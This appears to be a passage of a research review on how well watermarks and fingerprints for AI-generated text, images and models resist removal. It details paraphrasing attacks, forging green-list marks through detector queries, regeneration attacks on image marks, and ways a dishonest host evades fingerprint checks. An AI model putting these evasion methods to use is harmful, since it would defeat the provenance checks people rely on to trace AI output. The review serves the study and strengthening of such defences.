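The four studies in the table below all measured detection after one paraphrase, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts.

Luan and colleagues paraphrased watermarked text with two OpenAI models, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Wang and colleagues used DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, on text watermarked with a green-list scheme and three other schemes. Te Lintelo and colleagues trained a fixed green list into the weights of two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. They then paraphrased the output with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

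*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies watermarks that an outsider can request in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to favour certain tokens or words with certain initial letters, or to begin its sentences with letters that spell a secret string. The machine learning conference ICML used a similar method in 2026 to catch reviewers who had a language model do their work, and flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

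| Study | Watermark | Paraphraser | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | Green list set by the two preceding tokens | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.6 Luna | Over 99% | Under 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | Four schemes | DIPPER | 95–99.8% | 8–12% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Fixed green list in the weights | Qwen2.5-7B | 92–95% | 35–57% |
| Liu and colleagues | Instruction in the prompt | A language model | 94–99.6% | 45–63% |

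Luan and colleagues concluded that none of the schemes they tested remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing. Liu and colleagues, however, report that their watermarks were still detectable after three successive paraphrases. The two groups disagree partly because they judge detectability by different standards.

Liu and colleagues base that description on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. After three paraphrases, the AUC was 0.85 for favoured tokens, 0.87 for initial letters and 0.80 for the secret string. An owner who wants to accuse someone needs a threshold that unmarked texts rarely cross, and many marked texts can fall below it even when the AUC is high. With favoured tokens, the AUC after a single paraphrase was 0.89, yet 55% of the marked texts went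 undetected at a false positive rate of 1%.

Ng and colleagues used a criterion that errs in the opposite direction, by undercounting removals. They counted a watermark as removed only if z fell below 0, which is about the average for unmarked text. Pegasus succeeded on 23% of the texts, but its highest-scoring paraphrase had a z of 3.54, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed all of its paraphrases. For SynthID-Text, they similarly required an average score below 0.5, which Pegasus achieved on 14% of the texts. A detector with a low false positive rate would not necessarily catch the other 86%.

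Even on the same measure, results range from roughly 10% to roughly 50%. The watermarking scheme probably explains much of this gap. te Lintelo and colleagues used one green list for the whole text, and Liu and colleagues favoured the same tokens and letters throughout. The schemes that did worst rely on the preceding tokens or on each token's position, and paraphrasing changes both. Luan and colleagues saw the same tendency with the paraphraser held constant. Their watermark kept the most signal when one preceding token set the list and almost none when four did, although detection was below 10% in every version. The Pegasus result shows that a fixed list doesn't guarantee that a watermark will survive.

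Whether a watermark survives depends on the paraphraser, but not simply on how new the model is. In *Vaporizer*, the fixed-list texts had an average score of 4.2 after paraphrasing by BART and 0.9 after paraphrasing by Pegasus. In *VOW*, GPT-3.5 Turbo already pushed detection below 10%, so GPT-5.6 Luna had little left to remove. Repeating the paraphrase did not always weaken the watermark further. For two of the three watermarks that Liu and colleagues tested, the AUC was higher after the second round than after the first.

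The model that wrote the text also affects whether a watermark survives. Using the same method and paraphraser on two models, te Lintelo and colleagues detected 57% of the paraphrases for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 35% for OLMoE. These paraphrases were closer in meaning to the originals than a second answer to the same prompt was, so the marks did not disappear merely because the paraphraser had changed the subject.

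A longer text makes the watermark easier to detect only if some surplus of green tokens remains after rewriting. In the worked example, 31% of the tokens were green after rewriting, against 25% expected by chance. With the same small surplus, a document of about 830 tokens would reach a z-score of 4. But when Wang and colleagues tested texts of up to 500 tokens, the green-list watermark had an AUC of 0.41 after paraphrasing, which means the paraphrased texts tended to score slightly lower than human writing. Adding more text of that kind would not make the watermark detectable.

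### Is a watermark that survives everything possible?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) that no watermarking scheme, existing or future, can withstand every attack that preserves quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues described this argument and then tested its assumptions.

The attacker uses one tool to make a small random change to the text, such as rewording a phrase, and another to judge whether the result is still a good answer to the original prompt. The attacker keeps the change if the quality is still high enough, undoes it otherwise, and repeats this many times. The text takes a random walk through the set of good answers.

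If the walk can reach every good answer from every other and doesn't fall into a cycle, it settles into a fixed long-run distribution that depends on the two tools and not on the starting text. Whether the starting text carried a watermark then makes no difference, so a detector that rarely flags unmarked text will rarely flag the result. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking scheme. The final text only has to be as good as the original, and its meaning may be quite different.

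How long this takes depends on how quickly the walk forgets its starting point:

number of steps ≤ constant × 1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π ε))

Here ε is how far from the long-run distribution the attacker is willing to stop, and π is the long-run probability of the least likely good answer. The walk's memory is measured by g, the second-largest eigenvalue of its transition matrix, which is between 0 and 1. The middle factor is 10 when g is 0.9 and 10,000 when g is 0.9999.

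The argument assumes that small edits can lead from any good answer to any other while keeping every version good, that the result of the walk soon stops depending on the starting text, and that the attacker can judge quality reliably. Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt the first assumption, because changing one good story into another by small edits may require passing through muddled versions that the quality check would reject. They tested the other two assumptions on texts written by the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B.

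To test whether repeated changes hide a text's origin, researchers took two answers to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times, and had another language model identify which answer the result came from. Stronger models handled the few cases where the first one failed, and the origin could be identified in all 4,555 tests. The researchers also compared automatic quality checks with human opinions on 795 altered texts. The best checker achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false approvals) of only 77%.

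Attacking three watermarks in this way removed the mark from 26% of the texts on average, and from about 10% once human reviewers had excluded the texts that had become worse. The most successful combination, sentence-by-sentence rewriting of text with a semantic watermark, removed 75% of the marks before the human review and 49% after it.

These results count against the random walk as a practical attack, but they are less reassuring about removal in general. An attacker can remove a watermark without erasing every trace of the original text. A paraphrased contract may still be recognisable as a version of the original, even if a detector that looks only at the colours of the tokens finds nothing. Harel-Canada and colleagues also warned that better models might judge quality well enough to overcome the obstacle they had found, and the single paraphrases tested in 2026 often damaged watermarks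 more than their long sequences of edits did.

A better-supported reply is that removing the last part of a watermark also removes some of the text's content. Liu and colleagues gave 100 marked examples to RLCracker, a model its developers had trained by trial and error to remove watermarks, and then tested it. It evaded detection in more than 97% of cases, but its rewrites left out several substantive points on average. When the researchers counted only rewrites that lost no more than a minor detail or two, its success rate fell to between 26% and 38%, no better than an ordinary paraphrase.

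Kirchenbauer and colleagues also argue on economic grounds that someone who has a model as good as the watermarked one can write the text from scratch. That is true, but rewording a good draft may take less ability than writing it. If Pellworth's model has produced the right terms for a difficult contract, a weaker model can reword them.

### Learning the rule, and forging the mark

A paraphraser removes the watermark without knowing which tokens are green. An attacker who knows can replace just enough green tokens with red ones to evade detection and leave the rest of the text alone. The attacker can also spoof the watermark by favouring green tokens in a text that Pellworth's model did not generate.

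An outsider can first check whether a model uses a green-list watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial language model, describes a test for this. The tester repeatedly has the model choose between words while varying the text immediately before the choice and the text further back. With a green-list watermark, some immediate contexts make the model less likely to choose a given word, regardless of the earlier text, and others never do. More than one word must be plausible, because the watermark cannot change a nearly certain choice.

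To learn the lists, an attacker can collect marked text and count which tokens follow which contexts unusually often. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that discovering every list by brute force means submitting V^(1+h) tokens to a detector, where V is the size of the vocabulary and h is the number of preceding tokens that set the list. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50,000 tokens if the list is fixed, 2.5 billion if one preceding token sets it, and 125 trillion if two do. Schemes that survive editing well tend to use few preceding tokens, so they also tend to be easy to learn, and an attacker who knows only part of the lists may still be able to do harm.

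Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a compromise. The list depends on the candidate token and one of several preceding tokens, chosen by a secret rule. Changing a word then affects fewer of its neighbours, and an observer cannot easily tell which earlier token was used. They also suggested switching between several keys, but the detector must then try every key, which raises the number of chance matches.

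An attacker who can query the detector may not need to do all this counting. Luan and colleagues showed this on their own system, which lets a user learn whether each token is green or red. Their attacker generated text with a small local model, checked the colour of the model's first choice at each position, and used the second choice if the first was red. With half the vocabulary green, about 75% of the resulting tokens were green, and the attack used 1.5 queries per token. A test designed to flag only one in 100,000 unmarked texts identified all 1,000 forgeries as watermarked, and they were almost as fluent as genuinely watermarked texts. The same attack also worked on two other green-list watermarks, succeeding in every attempt on one and in 90% of attempts on the other.

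A detector that gives only an overall score can also leak the colours if the attacker compares the scores of two texts that differ in one place. Luan and colleagues cite earlier work by Pang and colleagues, who used such scores to remove and forge watermarks. Pellworth could limit the number of queries and watch for long runs of nearly identical texts. But a customer with a confidential contract may not want Pellworth to see it. *VOW* encrypts such texts to keep them private, which also prevents the detector's operator from noticing that someone is probing the detector.

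## Does a watermark in generated images survive re-processing?

Image watermarks survive everyday edits, such as compression and colour changes, much better than deliberate removal. In many of the most damaging attacks, a second image generator redraws the marked picture, which erases faint marks almost completely. Marks that shape the picture's composition resisted the first attacks of this kind, but by 2026 researchers could often remove these marks too, with little visible damage.

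### Three places for the mark

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise added to pictures. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a network called the decoder expands the finished latent into pixels. The model's owner can put a watermark in the finished picture, the decoder or the starting noise.

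To watermark a finished image, one neural network encodes a message in small pixel changes, and a second network reads it back. Developers train the two together, damaging the images before the second network reads them, so that the networks learn changes that survive. HiDDeN, StegaStamp and Google's SynthID for images all work this way. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that Google chose this design because it works with any generator, present or future. A watermark built into one generator would need its own detector.

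With Stable Signature, a method from Meta, the owner fine-tunes the decoder so that every picture it produces carries the owner's message. As with a text watermark trained into a model's weights, a thief can't simply skip the marking step, but would have to retrain or replace the decoder.

Tree-Ring puts the watermark in the starting noise. It writes a pattern of concentric rings into the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves of different wavelengths. The model then generates a picture as usual. To check a picture, the owner runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. Gaussian Shading, a later method, hides a many-bit message in the noise while preserving the noise's usual statistical distribution.

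### Why redrawing erases a faint mark

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the watermark. The attacker converts the marked picture into a generator's internal representation, adds random noise, and has the generator reconstruct a clean picture. The noise obscures the small changes that carry the watermark's message. The generator then fills in plausible detail based on its general training on pictures, and nothing in that training leads it to restore the message.

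They also proved a limit on what any detector can achieve afterwards:

share of marked images missed ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − LΔ/σ)

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and Δ is the total distance, in pixel values, between the marked image and the unmarked original. L is the factor by which the conversion stretches or shrinks that distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ equals LΔ, a detector that flags 1% of unmarked images must miss at least 91% of marked ones. If Δ is four times as large and σ stays the same, the theorem guarantees only that the detector misses at least 5%.

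The proof assumes that the watermark changes an existing picture by a limited amount, Δ, and that the attacker adds enough noise to match. That is a lot of noise, because the noise level σ applies to every number in the representation, while Δ is a total for the whole picture. A second theorem shows that the result will be close to the unmarked original if the generator can restore that original from the same amount of noise, which depends on how good the generator is.

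Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on 500 photographs and 500 generated images. It removed more than 99% of the marks for three of the four watermarking methods. Marks from the fourth, StegaStamp, survived until they added a lot of noise, which also lowered image quality. StegaStamp changes pictures more than the other three do. PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel similarity to the original, with higher values meaning a closer match. StegaStamp's marked photographs had a PSNR of 28.5 decibels, compared with 39 to 42 for the others.

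### Marks in the composition

Tree-Ring falls outside the proof because it doesn't alter an existing picture. It changes the starting noise, which produces a different picture, perhaps with the dog on the left instead of the right, so the attacker has no nearly identical original to recover. An attack that preserves the composition tends to preserve the mark too. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes a regenerated image as a new image with the same meaning, so a robust mark must survive that change. Researchers call such marks semantic, and often include StegaStamp among them because it changes broad gradients and textures as well as fine detail.

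In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2024) attacked both kinds of watermark without using a generator. They reasoned that a detector has to check the same properties in every picture. Because individual pixel values depend too much on the subject, they concluded that a robust mark must affect how strongly brightness varies at each scale, from fine grain to broad gradients. UnMarker crops 10% of the picture, disturbs the fine variation, and then disturbs the broad variation with specially fitted filters, using a measure of visual similarity to limit the damage.

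Kassis and Hengartner tested seven watermarks on 100 images each. The table compares UnMarker with diffusion regeneration for four of them, with the same crop in both attacks. The detectors' thresholds were set to flag about 1% of unmarked images, or 2% for Tree-Ring. The figures in brackets are LPIPS distances, which estimate how different two pictures look. They treat any distance above 0.15 as visible.

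| Watermark | Place | Detected after regeneration | Detected after UnMarker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | Finished picture | 0% (0.19) | 0% (0.08) |
| Stable Signature | Decoder | 0% (0.31) | 4% (0.05) |
| StegaStamp | Finished picture | 95% (0.33) | 43% (0.08) |
| Tree-Ring | Starting noise | 79% (0.31) | 40% (0.10) |

Kassis and Hengartner set too strict a standard when they call a watermark defeated once detection falls below 50%. They reason that a coin toss would catch half of the fakes, but it would also flag half of all genuine pictures. These detectors flag only one or two genuine pictures in a hundred, so a match would still be good evidence. But an owner whose detector misses 60% of copies can't rely on the watermark to find them.

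UnMarker's result on Tree-Ring also depends heavily on cropping the image. Without the crop, the detector still found 98% of the marks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports the same dependence. With the crop, UnMarker cut Tree-Ring detection to 18%, compared with 56% for GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that can redraw pictures. Without the crop, UnMarker removed fewer marks than GPT-4o.

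### A competition with known and unknown marks

The 2024 competition "Erasing the Invisible", held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, gave each team 300 watermarked images in each of two tracks. Teams knew the watermarking method but not its settings in one track, and knew nothing about the method in the other. The organisers scored how many watermarks a detector still found, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and how much quality the images had lost.

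StegaStamp had resisted Zhao's general attack better than other watermarks, but it was much easier to remove when attackers knew which method they were facing. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes how the winning team trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, on pairs of images until it suppressed StegaStamp's traces. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team placed fifth out of 65 removed the watermark from all 150 StegaStamp test images, with a quality loss of 0.13 on the competition's scale, where lower is better.

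### The 2026 evaluations

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, testing 32 watermarks against 34 attacks on 1,000 images from each of two collections. It measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.01%. No watermark survived every attack. Many modern watermarks tolerated moderate compression, blur and small crops, but rotations other than right angles defeated many that were otherwise robust. Regeneration with FLUX, a recent image generator, was among the most destructive attacks on watermarks added to finished images. Watermarks embedded in the starting noise, especially Gaussian Shading, survived regeneration much better.

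Attacks that removed more watermarks generally also changed the images more. Methods designed to remove watermarks gave the best compromise between removing the watermark and preserving the image, while ordinary noise and mild compression had little effect. Abud and colleagues recommend building the watermark into the generation process wherever possible.

*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how long that advice will hold. Its attack uses a public diffusion model to estimate the noise a picture started from, then adjusts the latent until it no longer correlates with that noise, while keeping the picture close to the original. If the watermark was added to a finished picture, rebuilding the picture through the public model also filters out much of the unnatural fine detail that carries the message. The attacker doesn't need the owner's detector or any knowledge of the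 watermark.

Cao and colleagues tested nine watermarks on 100 images each. Across the eight that carry a message, the average share of bits read correctly fell from 99.8% to 53.1%, where guessing gives 50%. For Gaussian Shading, it fell from 100% to 41.6%. Detection of Tree-Ring fell to 43%. MarkNull averaged 3.93 on a combined quality score, the best of the attacks compared. An older attack, which treats the image as a video frame and generates the next one, removed Tree-Ring completely but scored only 1.58 because objects in the image moved.

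The two evaluations agree about simple regeneration, which left 99.7% of Gaussian Shading's bits readable in Cao's tests, so their results differ because of attacks aimed at the starting noise. Several other attacks of this kind now exist. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes one that redraws the picture from fresh noise instead of adding noise to the marked image. A version of it cut Tree-Ring detection to 31% in Cao's tests. *WaveMark* (2026) also found that advanced attacks make marks in the starting noise less reliable.

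A detector can still find some watermarks when the average share of correct bits is close to 50%. MarkNull left an average of 65% of the bits correct for VINE, another of the nine watermarks. With a 100-bit message, 65 or more bits would match by chance in fewer than one in 500 unmarked images, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would still flag an image with 65% of its bits correct.

The same study found UnMarker much less effective than its inventors, Kassis and Hengartner, had reported. After the attack, 93% of Stable Signature's bits were still correct, compared with 53% in the original paper. Kassis and Hengartner had measured 98% when they left out the stage that disturbs fine detail, so the results may differ because the two groups ran the attack differently.

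### Marking over a mark

Adding a second watermark can also remove the first. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) argues that marking a picture and removing its mark are nearly the same mathematical problem, and that whoever marks a picture last can plausibly claim to have made it. Abud and colleagues found a narrower danger when they used 26 watermarking methods to attack all 32. Most marks were fairly resistant when the second mark used a different method, but applying the same method twice usually erased the first message. Methods with a secret key could survive if the second mark used a different key, and marks built into the generator were almost immune.

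A team including researchers at Ruhr University Bochum (2025) showed that an attacker can forge a semantic watermark on a real picture by changing the picture's latent representation. A detector may then attribute a genuine photograph to someone's image generator.

### Google's account of SynthID

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of marked images when the strength of the edits varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The best competing method detected 91% and 83%. In a separate study with human raters, SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any competing method.

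These figures are for ordinary edits. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security against deliberate attacks is impossible and that their main goal is to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale. They also trained the system to resist weak regeneration, such as passing a picture through an autoencoder.

Cao and colleagues tried nine attacks on 20 images from Imagen 3, a Google generator, and used Google's Gemini to check for the watermark. The autoencoder attack failed on every image, as Google's account would predict. The other eight, including Zhao's diffusion attack from 2023, succeeded on every image. With only 20 images, the true success rate of each could be as low as 86%, but even that would be a serious weakness. A faster version of MarkNull took half a second per image, so computing time is not much of a barrier. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer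 no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker worked more than half the time on several systems, including SynthID.

Removing a watermark may leave detectable traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 750 images produced by five attacks. Only one image had lost its watermark, stayed faithful to the original and escaped a detector trained to recognise tampering. Such a detector could help a platform flag suspicious images, but it is less useful to an owner because signs of tampering do not show whose watermark was there.

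### Box-free watermarks for image-processing models

Some owners watermark pictures to protect the model that made them. Suppose Pellworth sells a model that cleans up scanned pages. Pellworth could attach a second network that hides a copy of the company's logo in every cleaned page. A third network, the extractor, recovers the logo from marked pages and returns a blank image for all others. A rival who trains a surrogate on Pellworth's cleaned pages also trains it to reproduce the hidden logo, so Pellworth can recognise the surrogate from its output alone. Researchers call this a box-free watermark because the check requires neither the model's weights nor secret queries.

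*Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on two such schemes, tested on models that remove rain from photographs. The attack trains a network to change each marked picture as little as possible while making the extractor return a blank image. If the public can query the extractor, an attacker can use its outputs to estimate how each change to a picture affects the extracted image. With this access, the attack removed every mark from both schemes, with a PSNR of 41.8 decibels on one and 34.8 on the other. It could also replace the owner's logo with a different one.

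If the extractor is private, the attacker can build stand-ins for the owner's hiding network and extractor, train the removal network against them, and hope that it also works on the real system. An and colleagues tried six combinations of stand-ins against each scheme. The best removed every mark at a PSNR of about 31 to 35 decibels, but the worst removed only 4% of the marks in one scheme and 24% in the other. An attacker without access to the extractor can't easily tell which combination has worked. Every attempt to substitute a new logo failed in this setting.

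Keeping the extractor private therefore makes removal less certain and forgery harder. But the test may understate how well the schemes can resist. An and colleagues rebuilt one scheme without the noisy training images its inventors had used to strengthen it. The other was developed for medical images and already failed under mild JPEG compression.

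## Can owners of open-weight language models recognise a disguised copy?

An owner can often recognise a copied language model if the copier has done little to disguise it. Someone who hosts a copy and expects the owner to test it is much harder to catch, and in 2025 researchers defeated most of the secret questions others had devised for such tests. A watermark in everything the model writes is harder to evade, because the owner can look for it with ordinary questions, but further training weakens it.

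### Two copies exposed in 2024

On 29 May 2024 a team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4V and cost only $500 to train. Within days, users noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. A user called pzc163 complained on MiniCPM's Hugging Face page that the two models' code was the same apart from formatting and variable names. Both models also split text into tokens in the same way, including special tokens that the MiniCPM team had invented.

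The MiniCPM team responded to pzc163 with its own tests. Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's software after renaming. Better evidence was that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo strips, a skill it could not have learned from public data. The team had scanned and labelled the characters and trained MiniCPM to read them, but had published none of the images. On about 1,000 images, the two models gave the same answer 87% of the time, while no other pair of models in the test agreed on any.

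Two models that are usually right will usually agree, so shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. MiniCPM misread 194 images and Llama3-V misread 236, including 182 that MiniCPM also misread. If the errors were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 46. Some characters are harder to read than others, which would raise that number even for independent models. But the figures also imply that the two models gave the same wrong answer to roughly 120 images, which difficulty alone can't easily explain.

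Two of the three authors apologised and withdrew the model within a week, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). They said the third had written the code and they had failed to check its originality. They had already admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*.

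The other case is the Mistral model that a customer's employee leaked in January 2024. It appeared on Hugging Face as "miqu-1-70b". According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, users suspected Mistral because the model used Mistral's prompt format and some read "miqu" as short for "Mistral quantized". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that it was an old model, retrained from Meta's Llama 2, and that the leaked version carried a watermark. In his statement, he did not say what kind of watermark it was or whether it had helped to trace the leak. In *Might consider attribution*, a thread on the model's Hugging Face page, he suggested that the poster might credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal. One user in the thread wondered whether quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, had removed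 the watermark.

People recognised both copies from clues that nobody had planted for that purpose, and the weights were public in both cases. An owner has less evidence when a copy runs behind an API under another name.

### Planted and natural fingerprints

An owner with only black-box access can ask the suspect model questions and compare its replies with those of the original. Embedded fingerprints are the language-model version of a trigger set. The owner plants secret pairs of questions and answers in the model before releasing it. Instructional Fingerprinting does this by fine-tuning the model to give a fixed phrase when asked to decrypt a message. EditMF edits the weights to add facts about novels that do not exist. Pellworth could ask a rival's service to name the hero of one of these novels, and an unrelated model would have almost no chance of giving the planted name.

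If the owner planted nothing in the model, it can look for natural fingerprints, which are prompts that its own model answers distinctively. Software searches for them by repeatedly changing a prompt's tokens until the model gives a chosen reply that other models do not give. In ProFLingo, one such scheme, the chosen reply might be that the sun rises in the north. The search does not change the weights, so it does not reduce the model's quality. However, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, object that anyone who can query a model can find such prompts for it, so a stranger could also claim to own it.

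Some researchers train a classifier to recognise a model from the style of its replies. Such a classifier can choose only among the models it was trained on, so it is less useful against a newly released copy.

### A host who expects the test

Developers of fingerprints had mostly tested them against ordinary changes, such as light fine-tuning or a new system prompt (standing instructions that a host gives the model). In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) considered a dishonest host who has the stolen weights and controls every step between a question and the reply. The host knows how the fingerprinting scheme works, but not the secret questions, and the owner can only use the public API. The host must also keep the service useful and has no other model of the same quality. The researchers tested ten schemes on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models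 with about one billion and eight billion parameters, and found four weaknesses.

Many schemes count a fingerprint as present only if the expected words appear exactly. A host can evade this check by blocking the model's most likely words at the start of a reply, so that it answers differently. Doing this for every customer would spoil many good answers, particularly short factual ones.

Overconfidence, another weakness of fingerprints, lets the host avoid most of that damage. A model that has memorised a secret answer gives it a far higher probability than it gives an ordinary answer, so the host needs to interfere only when the probability is suspiciously high. The owner can't solve this by training the fingerprint less thoroughly, because a fingerprint with lower confidence disappears more easily in later fine-tuning.

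Natural fingerprints have a different problem. Their prompts look like gibberish because the search selects them only for the replies they produce. The host can use a small language model to measure how improbable each incoming prompt is and refuse the most improbable ones. This method separated 128 such fingerprints almost perfectly from real questions people had asked chatbots.

The remaining weakness is a statistical pattern that many replies share. One scheme trains the model to apply a green-list watermark only when it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as health, but the watermark also appears in other text. When the researchers had the model continue from a single common word, about 35% of the texts carried a detectable mark. A host can compare the model's word choices with another model's, learn some of the favoured combinations and suppress them.

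The evasion rate in the table is the share of secret questions that failed to identify the model. Usefulness is the average score on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, science and general knowledge, compared with the score before the attack.

| Type of fingerprint | Schemes | Evasion rate | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted questions and answers | 6 | 94–100% | Almost none to about 10% |
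| Prompts found by automated search | 3 | 100% | Almost none |
| Watermark limited to one subject | 1 | 65% | 8% |

These are the best results for the host, and some depend on the model or on how strictly the owner checks the answers. Against EditMF, for instance, the attack evaded about 95% of checks on a Qwen model but only about 70% on a Llama model when the owner asked each question in several ways.

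A host that evades most of an owner's questions can still be identified. EditMF's 94% means that one answer in 16 still comes back, and one correct name from a nonexistent novel may be enough to raise serious suspicion. The 65% result is even weaker for the host, because 35 in 100 replies passed a test that unmarked text should pass only once in 100. An owner who asks many questions would therefore have overwhelming evidence. Nasery and colleagues make a similar point about repeated questions, but warn that the host might learn which subject the owner keeps asking about and block it.

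One assumption behind these tests favours the owner, namely that the host won't have a second model reword every reply. The reason given is that a host with an equally good model would not need to steal one. But small paraphrasing models have removed many text watermarks, so a real host may have a simple attack that these tests leave out.

### Does iSeal meet the objection?

Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal for an owner who faces a host of this kind. A small network, called an encoder, turns a passage such as a news item into a string of hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters A to F). The encoder's weights come from a secret key that is never stored in the model, so someone without the key can't write a valid string. The owner fine-tunes the language model to turn these strings back into the original passages. To test a suspect service, a judge sends it an encoded passage and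 compares the reply with the original.

The comparison tolerates differences. It uses BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share, and accepts any reply above a threshold. The model also learns to give its answer in an error-correcting code, which adds redundant symbols. If n symbols of message become N symbols of code, the decoder can repair up to

(N − n) / 2

wrong symbols. With 40 symbols of message in 60 symbols of code, for example, the judge can recover the whole message even if the host has changed any ten.

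In the tests, iSeal identified 12 language models with up to 13 billion parameters every time, even after the researchers deleted words, substituted synonyms or paraphrased the replies. An owner who demonstrates a secret question in court reveals it, and the next thief can train the model to forget the answer. When the researchers simulated this with iSeal, other encoded passages still worked 99.8% of the time.

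Exact matching is therefore no longer a weakness, but the prompts are strings of hexadecimal characters, which do not look like natural questions. A host that drafts contracts could refuse such strings without losing many customers, although one that serves programmers might have to accept them. Error correction does not help if the host sends no answer, and Xiong and colleagues did not test whether a host could recognise and refuse their prompts. They also mostly altered finished replies, whereas the host in Nasery's tests interferes while the model is generating its reply.

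The fingerprint is also not always as harmless as they suggest. It lowered three models' scores on a standard set of language tests by one to three percentage points, but Mistral 7B's by nine, from 64% to 55%.

### Putting a text watermark into the weights

If every reply carried a watermark, owners wouldn't need to ask suspicious questions. Pellworth could ask a rival's service for an ordinary supply agreement and look for its own watermark in the result. But a thief can leave out the software that adds the watermark, so the watermark has to be built into the model's weights.

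One method is distillation, in which a copy of the model learns to match the original's token probabilities at every position while the original runs with the green-list watermarking software on. The copy then favours green tokens without the software, and the owner tests for this by counting them and calculating the usual z-score.

Other methods edit the weights directly. GaussMark adds a small amount of secret random noise to some of them. To check a text, the owner calculates the gradient g, the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more probable, and compares it with the noise ε:

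z = (ε · g) / (σ‖g‖)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. For unrelated text, z behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. For text from the marked model, z tends to be higher, because the noise pushed the model towards writing that text. A method called Unremovable adds a fixed random amount to each token's logit instead. It needs an extra component that popular open-weight models lack, so anyone can find that component and delete it.

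### What ordinary changes do to the mark

People routinely modify the open-weight models they download, without meaning to hide where the models came from. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested how well five watermarks for open-weight models survive such changes, using Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model. They measured detection in 200-token texts at a false positive rate of 5%.

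Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values, only 16 if it uses four bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It changed detection by no more than five percentage points for any of the watermarks. The rounding is meant to preserve the model's behaviour as closely as possible, and the watermark is part of that behaviour. Deleting half the weights with methods also designed to preserve behaviour did little more damage to the watermarks.

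Fine-tuning weakened the watermarks far more. When all the weights were trained on general web text, detection of the distilled green-list mark fell from 99% to 35% after 500 steps and to 22% after 2,500. Detection was no higher than 48% for any of the five watermarks after 500 steps. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights, did less damage, and detection was still 52% after 2,500 steps. Training on mathematics problems also left more of the mark in general text, but weakened it in answers about mathematics. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own field may therefore erase the watermark in the kind of text where the owner would look for it.

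Merging combines the weights of two related models into one, often to join their skills without further training. Merged models are common: users have shared more than 40,000 on Hugging Face. If a watermark is a change to the original weights, and the merged model takes a share α of its weights from the marked model and the rest from the original, then

merged weights = original weights + α × change

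So an equal merge halves the change. The tests used a slightly curved path between the two models instead of this straight average. There, an equal merge reduced detection of the distilled mark to 50%, and a merge that took 70% from the original reduced it to 17%.

More thorough training helps a watermark survive fine-tuning somewhat better. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into a small GPT-2 model using about nine billion tokens of text instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found 57% to 63% of the marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 47% after the usual training.

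The losses described here are accidental, but a thief can cause the same losses deliberately and will choose the most damaging change. A thief can merge the model with its unmarked original only if the owner has released that original or someone has leaked it, but fine-tuning on web text requires only things a thief can easily find.

### Training for the merge

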